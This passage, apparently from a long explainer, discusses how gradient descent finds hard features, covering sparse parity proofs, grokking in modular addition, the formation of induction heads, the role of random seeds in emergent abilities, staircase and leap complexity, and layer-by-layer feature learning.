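The experiments used standard training, but the main theorem in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* covers a more artificial version, with a special scheme for the initial weights and very large batches. Under these conditions, SGD can train a two-layer ReLU network to solve the puzzle. The number of neurons depends on k but not on n, so the proof doesn't rely on having enough neurons to cover every possible set of switches. Training takes about n^(k+1) examples over about n steps, or roughly n^k examples per batch, which is almost seven million for 51 switches and k = 4.

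In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) reduced the total to about n^(k−1), the number needed just to detect the gap. They used sign SGD, which uses only the direction of each slope. Each hidden neuron raises its weighted sum to the power k, and all its weights start at +1 or −1. At every step, the method shrinks each weight by a fixed proportion, then moves it by a fixed amount against its slope, unless the slope is too small to count.

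In about half the neurons, the initial signs of the relevant weights happen to suit the neuron's fixed output weight. In these neurons, the gradient exactly offsets the shrinkage, so the relevant weights stay at their starting values. The irrelevant weights get no push from the gradient and fade. With a learning rate of 0.1, they fall to 1% of their original size after 44 steps. In the other half, the gradient works against the relevant weights, so they fade along with the irrelevant ones.

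Chance and guidance played unusually distinct roles here. The random initialisation supplied the working weights in the finished network, and the gradient removed everything else. Little luck was needed. The k relevant switches have only 2^k patterns of signs, so a modest number of neurons will include all of them, even with thousands of switches in total. The difficult part was finding out which switches mattered, and the gradient did that.

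The improved theorem requires batches of about n^(k−1) examples and neurons that raise their totals to the power k. The second condition means the designer has to know k in advance, so the theorem can't explain how the networks in the experiments adapted to k without being given it.

Success may also depend on the starting weights of ±1, at least in puzzles with many relevant switches. Shoshani and Shamir studied ReLU networks whose initial weights come from a bell curve, which is closer to normal practice. They proved that the average squared correlation between such a neuron's on-off state and the bulb is less than 6 × e^(−k/4). With k = 200 relevant switches, that bound is about 10^−21. Gradient descent with a little random noise added at each step then follows almost the same random walk as it would with no gradient. For puzzles of that size, "blind" is a fair description of training,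 even though backpropagation still computes every slope correctly.

Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, compared the two kinds of starting weights on the extreme case in which every switch is relevant. With starting weights of ±1, gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network learns the puzzle in a reasonable number of steps, even if the weights vary very slightly around those values. With bell-curve weights, noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing unless the number of steps grows exponentially with n.

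Neither negative result rules out learning at the small values of k used in the experiments. For k = 3, Shoshani and Shamir's bound is 2.8, which restricts nothing because a squared correlation never exceeds 1. Their theorem about training typically takes effect only with hundreds of relevant switches. For small k, the experiments show that training works from ordinary initial weights, and the proofs explain why it works from particular ones.

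### As slow as trying every set

Although gradient descent doesn't try sets of switches one by one, it isn't much faster than a program that does. The number of possible sets of k switches grows as n^k. Kou and colleagues' method needs about n^(k−1) examples, and each example yields a slope for each of the n switches, so it computes about n^k slopes in total. With 51 switches and k = 4, there are 249,900 possible sets, while a neuron's signal first equals the noise at 380,000 examples.

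The theoretical reason for this similarity is a statistical query bound, under which learners that rely on noisy averages need at least around n^k measurements. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) stresses that such bounds are only a heuristic for SGD. If guided and exhaustive searches both take about n^k operations, how long a network takes can't show which one it is performing. The evidence has to come from the distribution of finishing times and the weights.

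Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026) show in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* that the two kinds of search are opposite ends of a continuous range. They consider a learner that receives every slope with a limited error and can't change its hidden weights if all the reported slopes are zero. They ask how many neurons it needs before the relevant switches become detectable.

A network can use a few neurons that each respond to all n switches, as in the worked example. The signal is then faint, so the slopes have to be very precise. It can instead use a separate neuron for every possible set of k − 1 switches. Some of these respond strongly to the puzzle, so rough slopes are enough, but the network needs about n^(k−1) neurons and is in effect checking a list of candidates in parallel. Between these two extremes, each neuron can respond to a pool of s switches. The signal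 in a suitable pool is about s^(−(k−1)/2), and covering all the possibilities takes roughly (n/s)^(k−1) neurons.

With 100 switches and k = 3, ignoring constants, pools of all 100 switches need about 10,000 examples and only a handful of neurons, while pools of ten need about 100 examples and 100 neurons. Across this range, the number of examples times the number of neurons stays near n^(k−1), as long as the neurons compute different things. Singh and colleagues stress that near-duplicate neurons add nothing to what the gradient can detect, which may partly explain why adding millions of neurons did so little in the earlier experiments.

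## Is there hidden progress behind sudden learning in other networks?

Sparse parity is a convenient test because the theory predicts which weights should grow. For most sudden improvements, researchers don't know what to look for until they have worked out how the finished network does the task. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked this out for a small Transformer that learned a kind of addition.

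In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 112, then 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others, which is the usual sign that a network has memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI named this delayed generalisation "grokking".

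Grokking looks like a better case for blind trial than sparse parity does. A network learning sparse parity has a high error throughout the flat stretch, so there is always something to correct. In grokking, the training error is already close to zero and its gradient has almost vanished, yet the network later finds a better solution.

### The random-walk explanation

Beren Millidge's *Grokking Grokking* (2022) proposes an explanation that he labelled speculative. If a network has only slightly more weights than it needs, the settings that fit the training data perfectly form isolated regions in the space of weights, and SGD gets stuck in whichever one it reaches. If it has far more weights than it needs, there are infinitely many such settings, and they form a connected surface. SGD first reaches an arbitrary point on this surface, probably one where the network has only memorised. The slope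 there is zero, but the randomness of the batches keeps moving the weights along the surface until they happen to enter a region where the network generalises.

This would explain why the wait is so long and why the training error shows no sign of the coming improvement. It would also suggest a role for weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the general solutions have small weights, this shrinking leaves less of the surface to explore.

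A pure random walk could leave a good region as easily as it entered, but networks rarely go back to memorising. In *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), Millidge gave two possible reasons. Batch noise moves the weights further where the surrounding landscape is steep, so on average they drift toward flatter regions, which he expects to generalise better. Flat regions also have much more volume, so even an undirected walk would spend most of its time there. The first reason makes the walk less blind, because the noise pushes the weights in a consistent direction on average.

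### Addition on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that their network adds numbers by turning them into angles. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and sums wrap around correctly because 113 steps lead back to the start. The network finds the sine and cosine of the combined angle using standard identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then scores each possible answer c by subtracting the angle for c from the combined angle and taking the cosine of the difference. For the right answer, the difference is zero, which gives the highest possible score, 1.

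With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, almost a full turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. With equal weights, the right answer would total 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 only about 1.4. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

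Knowing the method, they could look for it earlier in training with two progress measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it falls as the circular method improves. Excluded loss removes those frequencies and measures the error on the training pairs, so it rises as the network comes to depend on the circular method instead of memorised answers. Together, they divide training into three phases:

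| Phase | Passes through the data | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

For about 8,000 passes, the network was moving from memorised answers to a general method, but its visible performance did not change. It then improved suddenly as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

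The progress measures alone don't rule out a random walk. Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by examining the finished network, and a random walk also gets closer, on average, to wherever it ends up. Their training method is stronger evidence against one. Every step used all the training pairs, so there was no batch noise to produce a random walk, and the initial weights determined the rest of the run. Batch noise might still contribute to grokking in other settings, but grokking doesn't require it.

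### What moves the weights after memorisation

If neither the training error nor batch noise was pushing the weights toward the general solution, weight decay is the obvious candidate. Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delayed grokking, and that their networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a technique that discourages overfitting). Vimal Thilak and colleagues argue that instabilities in the training method can sometimes have the same effect.

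Muşat (2025) proves in *The Geometry of Grokking* that, in the limit of very small learning rates and very weak weight decay, a network that has memorised its data moves along the surface of perfect fits so as to reduce the overall size of its weights. This account keeps Millidge's surface but gives the movement along it a direction.

A theorem in a slide presentation from Microsoft (2024) gives the time of the jump as log(α)/λ, where α is the scale of the initial weights and λ is the strength of weight decay. Decay alone would take this long to shrink the weights from α to 1. In the limit of large α and small λ, the network still behaves like a method with fixed features at 99.9% of that time. At 100.1%, it has learned new features and meets the mathematical conditions for a solution that separates the classes by the widest margin. A change can therefore be extremely abrupt even when its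 timing does not depend on chance.

However, this guidance comes from weight decay, which engineers choose to add, and not from the error on the examples. In modular addition, smaller weights do work better on new pairs, but nothing in the training pairs shows that they will.

Chance also affects which version of the circular method a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the Transformers analyzed by Nanda and colleagues used three to eight frequencies, and that different training settings can produce different mechanisms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes how the frequencies emerge to a lottery ticket mechanism, which would make the random initial weights important.

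### How language models learn to continue a repeated sequence

Early in training, language models also change abruptly. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next one. Their attention heads let each position collect information from earlier positions. Some of these heads become induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. For example, after "a b c a b", they predict "c".

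*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, explains that this takes at least two heads. A previous-token head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "c" carries the information "preceded by b". At the final "b", an induction head in a later layer finds the position with that record and copies its token, "c", to the output. Neither head seems much use without the other, so the circuit looks hard to find gradually.

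In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested how the parts interact. They gave two-layer Transformers two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image matching one of them, and asked for its label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the networks had to copy the right one from the sequence. For a long time the networks chose between the two labels at random, then quickly became almost perfect.

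They then repeated the experiment with some parts of the circuit held at their correct values throughout training. The circuit has three main parts, which pass information to the next position, match the current image to an earlier one, and copy the label. Normally, the abrupt change came after about 200,000 steps. With the first part supplied, it came after about 75,000. When the network had to learn only the matching or only the copying, the plateau largely disappeared and the loss fell fairly smoothly. The abruptness therefore came from several parts having to develop together, much as in the simplified parity network.

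*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reached a similar result by tracking 19 quantities in a Transformer as it trained. Only three of them drove the induction head to form. When only those three were free to change, training produced almost the same curve, shifted slightly earlier.

In language models, the timing is surprisingly regular. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training steps before induction heads form is approximately

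steps ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of passages in a batch and C is the length of each passage in tokens. With passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps for batches of 16 and about 780 for batches of 512. Across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, the predicted and observed amounts of training text had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. Repeating six of the setups with three sets of random choices gave similar times. If induction heads were lucky finds, bigger models should find them sooner, because they have more heads in which to get lucky.

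For induction heads to form, the training text also has to make them useful. Aoyama and colleagues saw none form when passages were 16 tokens or shorter, or when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair of tokens.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, identified another requirement by transplanting parts of a trained language model into one with random weights. They measured the benefit after training on 30 million words, using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Transplanting all the layers between input and output reduced it from 88.4 to 70.9. Smaller transplants gave these shares of that gain:

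| Transplanted parts | Share of the gain |
|---|---|
| First layer only | 14% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% |
| First layer and all six heads | 79% |

The previous-token heads depend on the first layer because it supplies a signal that is the same at every position, which they use to look one place back whatever the token is. Fittschen and colleagues also built the circuit by hand, using a few measurements of the trained model but none of its weights. The hand-built circuit gave the full benefit, so the head start came from what the circuit computes and not from knowledge of English stored in the weights.

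They also found that chance determined which of a model's 144 heads became induction heads. They trained the model three times with the same initial weights in its middle layers, changing the order of the text, the way it was split into tokens and the initial numbers representing each token. Induction heads formed every time, but in different places in each run.

### Abilities that some runs never show

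Other abilities are much less dependable. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in their seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. At each network size, they used 200 seeds for adding long numbers and 250 for counting. The addition networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some networks doing well and others failing.

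The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the split was not just a result of counting an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure. The groups also appeared in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. Zhao and colleagues randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did 80 runs with different random seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, some runs scored close to zero because the model had not learned the answer format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. When MMLU made up more than 20%, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher.

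Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with published snapshots from throughout training. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at very different times in different seeds, and some small models never acquired it. All ten seeds succeeded at the two largest sizes, and larger models learned faster on average. This differs from the result of Aoyama and colleagues, but the two studies also measured different things. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when heads began attending to the right token, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the right answer to a single prompt became the model's top prediction.

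They then copied attention patterns from the first snapshot with the ability into the snapshot before it. With patterns from up to 16 heads, the earlier model could do most of what the later one could. Much of what the ability required was therefore already in place, but a few heads did not yet attend to the right tokens. Most of the snapshots were 1,000 steps apart, so a change that looks instantaneous could have built up over hundreds of steps.

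### Lucky timing on a guided path

Random timing doesn't require a random search. Suppose an ability needs three equally strong parts that grow like the relevant weights in the simplified parity network. From a starting strength of u, they take 1/u − 1 units of time to reach full strength, which we can set at 1. If training stops at time 150, three seeds could turn out like this:

| Starting strength | Time needed to reach 1 | Result when training stops |
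|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 49 | ability present |
| 0.01 | 99 | ability present |
| 0.005 | 199 | strength 0.02, no visible ability |

All three runs follow the slope at every step. Judged by final scores alone, two succeeded and one failed completely, although the failed run needed only 49 more units of time. Larger models may be more reliable partly because they have more starting points. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that each second-layer head could learn the task they studied on its own, but at a different speed, and that the fastest became the strongest when all of them trained together.

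Chance can also affect which rule a network learns. Zhao and colleagues trained small Transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules give different answers, most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned to apply the word-order rule consistently. More training wouldn't necessarily correct these networks, because the word-order rule makes no errors on the question examples.

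We can't use final scores to tell which of these explanations applies to a particular ability, or to rule out a blind search. But an artificial task studied by Baherwani and colleagues suggests the search is guided. They trained a one-layer Transformer to predict 16 bits, each the parity of three bits from an earlier set. It learned the outputs in sudden jumps, whose order and timing varied between seeds. Each prediction is a small sparse parity problem, and researchers have found a gradient signal during the plateau in problems of this kind. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention heads toward the right bits, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

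The order in which abilities appear varies less across language models than the timing does. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean identical orders. Combined tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals, mostly appeared after the skills they combine. A consistent order is only weak evidence of guided search, because a blind search would also tend to find easy patterns first. The agreement also depended on using the same accuracy threshold for every model, and it did not hold when each model was measured against its own best score.

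### Watching features form

Researchers can also track features without choosing an ability in advance. They train a second network to describe a language model's activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary, where each entry stands for a feature. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted a single dictionary to 32 snapshots of a Pythia model to follow the same features through training.

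Some features existed in the random initial weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the larger of two models, which has 6.9 billion weights, features that respond to the previous token appeared between around steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that help continue repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Some features grew gradually and others appeared abruptly. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

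Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) give chance a larger role at the start of training in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They identified about 50 long-lasting features in each of two smaller Pythia models. By step 1,000, when the smaller of the two still predicted text poorly, 73% of these features were present in one model and 59% in the other. About a third were already weakly active before training began, which suggests that training strengthened some features that the random weights happened to contain.

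Those percentages partly reflect how Stecher and colleagues chose the features. They counted a feature as long-lasting only if it was stable in at least four of six snapshots, which excludes any feature that first appeared late. They also trained a separate dictionary for each snapshot and matched the features afterwards. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that this kind of matching is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different features. Some features may therefore only seem to appear or disappear because of the measuring method. Even a perfect record of when features appear wouldn't show what produced them. Finding that out requires experiments that change the training itself, like those on induction heads.

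## How do simple features make complex ones findable?

People can sometimes interpret the connections in a trained vision network, and these offer a clue to how one feature could help training find another. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections between neurons in InceptionV1, a network trained to give photographs one of a thousand labels. Neurons in the early layers responded to edges and patches of texture. Later ones responded to curves and corners, and later still to eyes, wheels and windows. One neuron that responded to dog heads had strong connections from neurons for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car neuron similarly combined wheels, windows and car bodies, and neurons for many different objects relied on the same edge detectors.

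This describes the finished network but doesn't explain how training produced it. Fur alone makes "dog" a better guess than "truck". If each part lowers the error a little by itself, the slope can lead training to the parts one at a time. The problem would be similar to the sparse parity puzzle, with four parts to find at once, if eyes, snout, fur and tongue were useful only in combination.

### Climbing a staircase

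Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, made this idea exact with a variation on the switch puzzle. Suppose the switches control a dial instead of a bulb. Each switch is still +1 or −1, and the dial shows

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The last term is an ordinary three-switch parity. The other two are simpler patterns that use some of the same switches. Abbe and colleagues call this sum a staircase, because each term adds one switch to the term before.

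A single ReLU neuron shows what the extra terms do. The loss is the same as in the five-switch puzzle, so each weight's slope is again the average of −y times its switch, counting settings where the neuron is inactive as zero. The weights start close to zero and the bias is positive, so the neuron is active for every setting. Multiplying the dial by x₁ gives 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which averages 1, while multiplying it by any other switch gives an average of zero. Since w₁ is the only weight with a nonzero slope, it is the only one that grows.

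Once w₁ is larger than the bias, the neuron is active only when x₁ is up. In those settings the dial shows 1 + x₂ + x₂x₃, which tends to be higher when x₂ is up, so w₂ now has a slope too. The third switch becomes detectable in a neuron that is active only when x₁ and x₂ are both up, because the dial then shows 2 + x₃. This requires a suitable bias.

| Neuron is active when | Slope for w₁ | Slope for w₂ | Slope for w₃ | Slope for irrelevant weights |
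|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ is up | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ are both up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/4 | 0 |

If the dial showed only x₁x₂x₃, every slope in the first two rows would be zero. The slope for w₃ in the last row would still be −1/4, but nothing would move the neuron into the state in that row. The simple terms bring the network to a place where the signal for x₃ exists, but they don't change that signal.

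Real networks start from random weights, which make the lone product faintly detectable through the Fourier gap. With 100 switches, the signal for the product's relevant weights is of order 1/100, while the signal for x₁ in the staircase is of order 1. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the signal, so the first step of the staircase takes roughly ten thousand times fewer examples than the lone product.

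Abbe and colleagues tested a longer staircase with 30 switches and ten terms, the last of which was the product of ten switches. They used a five-layer residual network, in which each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, matching the terms in order from shortest to longest. When trained in the same way on the ten-switch product alone, the same network made no progress, although it had learned that product when simpler terms led up to it.

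Their theorem covers a different kind of network, whose neurons square their weighted sums. A switch times itself is 1, so (x₁x₂ + x₃)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂x₃. A neuron that receives the earlier feature x₁x₂ and the raw switch x₃ can therefore compute the next term, x₁x₂x₃. With 100 switches there are 161,700 sets of three, but only 98 ways to add one switch to x₁x₂. Abbe and colleagues proved that SGD, applied one neuron at a time and layer by layer, learns staircases like this in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of switches. The staircase can branch, as long as every term with two or more switches contains another term that is one switch shorter.

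A staircase is like the version of Arthur's lock in which the letters must be found in a set order. The lock's user has to find each letter by trial, but in a staircase the slopes directly identify the next switch.

### The largest step

Many targets have gaps in the staircase. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure them with a quantity called the leap. Put the terms of the target in whatever order keeps the steps smallest, and count how many new switches each term brings in. The leap is the largest of these counts. They conjecture that SGD with one fresh example per step needs about n^(leap − 1) steps, or about n if the leap is 1, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For 100 switches, this gives:

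| Target | Leap | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

All four targets contain the same four-switch product. Adding x₁ to the product makes learning a hundred times faster, and adding x₁x₂ makes learning ten thousand times faster, although either addition gives the network more to learn.

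An experiment tested this stepwise learning by training a two-layer network with 300 neurons on 100 switches. The target had four terms, containing the first switch, the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14. These terms bring in 1, 4, 4 and 5 new switches, so learning them should take about 100 steps, a million, another million and 100 million. The network learned the terms in that order, and its error fell in separate drops with plateaus between them. Without the other terms, the 14-switch product would have a leap of 14 and a predicted learning time of 10^26 steps.

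The plateaus are stretches near saddle points, where the slope is almost zero but some directions still lead down. Crossing each one means solving a small parity puzzle. To cross a leap of 4, the network must detect four new switches together, which takes about n³ training steps, the same as an ordinary four-switch parity. Because of what the network has already learned, the rest of the pattern doesn't add to that number.

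The proof covers a narrower case than the conjecture. It assumes that the inputs follow a bell curve, that the first layer of a two-layer network is trained before the second, and that the leaps grow from one term to the next. The conjecture excludes a negligible set of targets whose coefficients have special values. It also assumes that the target depends on a small, fixed number of inputs, which isn't obviously true of photographs or text.

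### Filtering images layer by layer

Nobody can calculate the leap of a photograph, because there is no formula for "dog" to split into terms. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, instead propose a procedure that imitates how training builds features and also runs on real images. They call it Neural LoFi. It sorts examples into two classes, and works as follows:

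1. Describe each example by a list of features, which at first are just the raw inputs, such as pixels. Give it a label y that is positive for one class and negative for the other, and averages zero.
2. Consider every weighted sum of the features, called a direction. Square its value for each example, multiply by y and average over the examples. Keep the directions for which this average is furthest from zero, along with the one that correlates most strongly with y before squaring.
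3. Mix the chosen directions at random in many different ways and pass every mixture through a nonlinear function. The results are the features for the next layer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then fit a simple rule that predicts the label from the final features.

In step 2, the averages for all pairs of features form a matrix. The best directions are its eigenvectors, which a standard calculation finds without testing directions one by one.

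The switches show why the second layer can find things the first can't. Take the target

y = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

and the direction (x₁ + x₂)/√2. Its square is 1 + x₁x₂, and the average of y times this is 1. For an irrelevant switch such as x₅, the square is always 1 and the average is 0. The first layer therefore finds the pair x₁ and x₂, and in the same way x₃ and x₄. It can't detect the four-switch product, because squaring a sum of switches never gives a product of more than two.

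The nonlinear step then turns x₁ + x₂ into features that contain x₁x₂, and x₃ + x₄ into features that contain x₃x₄. In the next layer, the direction (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)/√2 squares to 1 + x₁x₂x₃x₄, and the average of this square times y is again 1. Depth helps with such targets because it reduces a pattern in four inputs to a pattern in two features, so each layer only has to find a pair. It would not help if the pairs were unrelated to the label.

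Dandi and colleagues derive the procedure from gradient descent by assuming that the layers train in turn and that the initial weights are very small, and much smaller in later layers than in earlier ones. Early in training, each direction in a neuron's weights grows or shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the average in step 2. Small differences in rate therefore soon become large differences in size. By the time one direction has grown tenfold, another that grows twice as fast has grown a hundredfold. The data determine which directions stand out, and each neuron mixes the directions in a way that depends on its random initial weights.

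As in the parity puzzle, a direction can stand out only if its true average is larger than the random error from using a limited number of examples. This predicts how many examples each feature needs.

To test it, Dandi and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles. They calculated the directions from samples of different sizes and compared them with the directions from 60,000 images. As the samples grew, individual directions began to match those from the 60,000 images near the predicted sample sizes. LoFi also made fewer errors than methods that used fixed random features. Keeping more directions didn't always help, perhaps because the weaker ones are mostly noise when data are scarce.

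In a version for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, the first directions it found in the raw pixels were a filter for colour and then filters for contrast and edges. Trained vision networks usually have similar filters in their early layers. When Dandi and colleagues followed one feature through successive layers, it responded to edges in general at first, and later only to more structured patterns. Averages weighted by the label produced the beginnings of the hierarchy that Olah and colleagues found, without backpropagation or any trial of random filters.

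With little data or few training steps, LoFi matched or beat gradient descent, but gradient descent overtook it with more data and longer training. In four-layer networks trained by gradient descent one layer at a time, each layer moved toward LoFi's features during its own turn. These distinct stages disappeared when all the layers trained together. LoFi is therefore a model of early, layer-by-layer learning, and Dandi and colleagues don't present it as a rival to backpropagation. LoFi leaves out patterns that squares can't reveal, the effect of using the same examples many times, and any influence of later layers on earlier ones.

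### How depth reduces the data needed

In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) study how much data this kind of layering could save. Their target has two hidden stages. Random inputs first combine into a smaller number of hidden features, each a sum of products of two inputs. The hidden features then combine into a single number in the same way, and the label is a function of that number.

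Suppose there are 100 inputs and 10 hidden features, and the label is simply the final number. Someone who ignored the stages would have to fit a polynomial in which up to four inputs multiply together, which has about 4.4 million coefficients. Fitting the stages separately takes about 50,500 coefficients for the hidden features and 55 for their combination. The formulas for the number of examples show a similar saving:

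| Method | Order of growth for n inputs and √n hidden features | With 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed features | n⁴ | 100,000,000 |
| Learning the stages in turn | n^2.5 | 100,000 |

The second figure is for a procedure much like LoFi, which calculates the important directions from averages without SGD. Tabanelli and colleagues proved that some of these averages come out as expected when the number of hidden features grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of inputs. They also proved that the second stage works if it is given the correct hidden features, but it remains a conjecture that the procedure can find those features itself. In simulations with 80 to 140 inputs, the error dropped near the predicted number of examples, even with more hidden features than the proof allows.

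Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, proves that SGD, applied one layer at a time to residual networks, can learn every label in a hierarchy with data and computation that grow only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Each training example has many labels. Some, such as "dark region", are simple functions of the input, and others, such as "wheel" or "car", are simple functions of easier labels. If each label depends on three simpler ones, a label ten levels up can depend on as many as 59,049 inputs, but no single step involves more than three. The training procedure doesn't need to know which labels are the simple ones.

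Earlier theorems of this kind covered only shallow hierarchies, whose depth grows at most with the logarithm of the size of the problem. Daniely's theorem covers much deeper ones, and in principle any calculation that a reasonably sized circuit can perform could appear as one of the labels. The extra labels make this possible, because with only the final label, learning the same target could be as hard as breaking a code.

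Daniely also considers people as a possible source of these helpful labels. They can point out a car's wheels, windows and curves, even though they can't explain exactly how they recognize the car. In a simplified model, the brain is a circuit and each label is a majority vote among a random selection of its parts. With enough such labels, a learnable hierarchy almost certainly exists. Daniely suggests that the internet has given language models something similar, a huge number of examples at every level of difficulty. But the theorem requires every example to come with all its labels, and Daniely notes that real datasets usually give only one, so a photograph labelled "dog" usually isn't also labelled "animal".

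### When lower layers need help from above

Most of these results train the lower layers first and then leave them alone. Engineers normally train all the layers together, and Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that this matters because lower layers often get their features slightly wrong at first. Their example is the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, the lower layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and the higher layers would use it to build the complicated part in brackets. But the lower layers, trained alone, fit the whole target as closely as they can. Since x₃ affects the complicated part, they include some of it, and might learn something like (x₁² + 0.32x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴ instead. If the lower layers then stop training, every layer above has to work with a feature that has x₃ mixed into it.

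Joint training can repair this. As the higher layers learn the complicated part, the remaining error depends less on x₃, and following the slopes removes x₃ from the lower layers' features. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. They prove that the error in a lower feature depends on how much the next unlearned layer contributes to the target. If that layer contributes a tenth as much as the feature's own layer, the squared error in the feature is around a hundredth. Once the network has learned that layer, the feature's remaining error depends on the next layer up, which contributes even less.

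A similar effect appeared in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Training only the first layer for 80 passes through the training images produced filters with recognizable patterns, but the filters stopped improving. They became clearer when the other layers trained as well. In other image networks, training one layer at a time gave lower accuracy than training all the layers together, with a visible gap by the second layer. In networks of moderate width, layerwise training stopped improving accuracy after about three layers.

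Allen-Zhu and Li's main theorem shows that a variant of SGD can learn certain hierarchical targets by combining forward learning with backward correction. Methods with fixed features would need vastly more data, and Allen-Zhu and Li do not believe that layerwise training could learn these targets efficiently either. The theorem requires that the neurons square their inputs, that each layer of the target matter much less than the one before, and that the number of layers grow no faster than log log n, which is still below 5 for a million inputs. Daniely's theorem does not need backward correction because the data include a label for every intermediate step.

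In backward feature correction, the lower layers start with roughly the right features. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* describes a case where they have no useful signal at all. The target is the four-switch parity x₁x₂x₃x₄, and the neurons square their weighted sums. A network can compute this parity in two stages:

h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂  
h₂ = (x₃ + x₄)² = 2 + 2x₃x₄  
(h₁ + h₂ − 4)² = 8 + 8x₁x₂x₃x₄

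Here x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ are the simple features needed for the complex one, but neither correlates with the label. A first layer trained alone can produce only sums of single switches and two-switch products. Any such sum multiplied by a four-switch product averages zero, so the layer's slopes are exactly zero whatever its weights. LoFi would fail at the first layer for the same reason.

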